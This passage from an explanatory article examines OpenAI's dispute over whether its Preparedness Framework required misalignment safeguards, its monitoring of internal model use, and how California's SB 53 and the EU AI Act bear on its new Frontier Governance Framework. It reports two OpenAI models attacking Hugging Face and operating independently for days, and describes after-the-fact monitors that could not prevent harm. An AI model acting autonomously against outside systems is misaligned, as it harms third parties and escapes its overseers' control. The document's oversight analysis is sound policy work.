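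OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. The framework uses that phrase to describe the risk, but the safeguard requirement beside it contains no such condition. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a future version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the question before releasing the model.

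OpenAI's interpretation is arguable, but its evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was weak. It had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the same card, it described the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours of analysis.

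OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use would have been inadequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The monitors reviewed activity after it happened, so they could not prevent harm. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI would have needed more than this monitoring to justify using the model internally.

The dispute led to a rare public statement about SAG's opinion. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including SAG, had confirmed that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy. The spokesperson did not explain how SAG had reached this view without a robust test.

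The issue returned in July 2026, after two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also treated as High in biology. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked, "where are the safeguards now". If GPT-5.6 Sol has long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed a misalignment report for it on either reading of the line about tracked categories, whether because of biology or cybersecurity.

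OpenAI has disclosed more about misalignment since the agent card. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card includes a section on misalignment and internal deployment, and the GPT-6 Astra card reports a new set of alignment tests. In August 2026, OpenAI described a stronger monitoring system for internal work, which is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The system addresses the main weakness OpenAI admitted in February.

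### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, the report mainly covers the model's uses and restrictions, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

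The act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts material must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. These rules are stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which lets OpenAI redact or summarize without explaining each omission.

The European Union's AI Act has required frontier developers to maintain a safety framework since August 2025. They can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a company normally gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model by the time it puts the model on the market. It has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Regulators may therefore learn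 much more than the public.

METR's sample framework for the code (2025) illustrates what companies have to document. It has sections on how a company determines whether a risk is acceptable, how well its safeguards work, and what independent assessors do. These sections cover some of the same material as a Safeguards Report, including some that OpenAI left out of its recent biology cards.

### OpenAI's answer to both laws

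The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as OpenAI's safety framework in California and as the public summary of its framework in the EU. OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it says is the same document that California calls a transparency report. It also publishes details in system cards. It does not say which parts of the report only regulators will see.

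The new document defines Tier 2 and Tier 3 capabilities in biology the same way the Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical. But its threshold for harm is much lower, so OpenAI has to consider dangers that SAG can ignore. A poisoning that killed 60 people would fall under the new document but not the Preparedness Framework. Evidence that satisfied SAG in 2025 might not show that this smaller but more likely kind of harm is acceptably rare.

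OpenAI also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It has not published such an estimate with any of its findings that biological safeguards were sufficient. An estimate would be uncertain, but it would show more about what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice than anything OpenAI has published.

OpenAI now also addresses misalignment more clearly, by assessing "loss of control" as a separate risk for the models the document covers, whether or not they are High in cybersecurity. Its tiers for this risk are mostly exploratory, but the assessment does not depend on resolving the dispute over the wording of the Preparedness Framework.

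The rules on updating reports are more specific than SAG's duty to review safeguards that may be failing. For models subject to the EU act, OpenAI must reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risk. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip that update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception could apply often at OpenAI's recent pace of releases.

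The *Frontier Governance Framework* may also have weakened the legal force of the Preparedness Framework. In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the set of commitments that California law made binding. In May, OpenAI designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose, and it contains neither the line about misalignment reports nor the promise to publish "decisive" context. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, but anyone bringing the same complaint today would first have to show that the law still obliges OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework.
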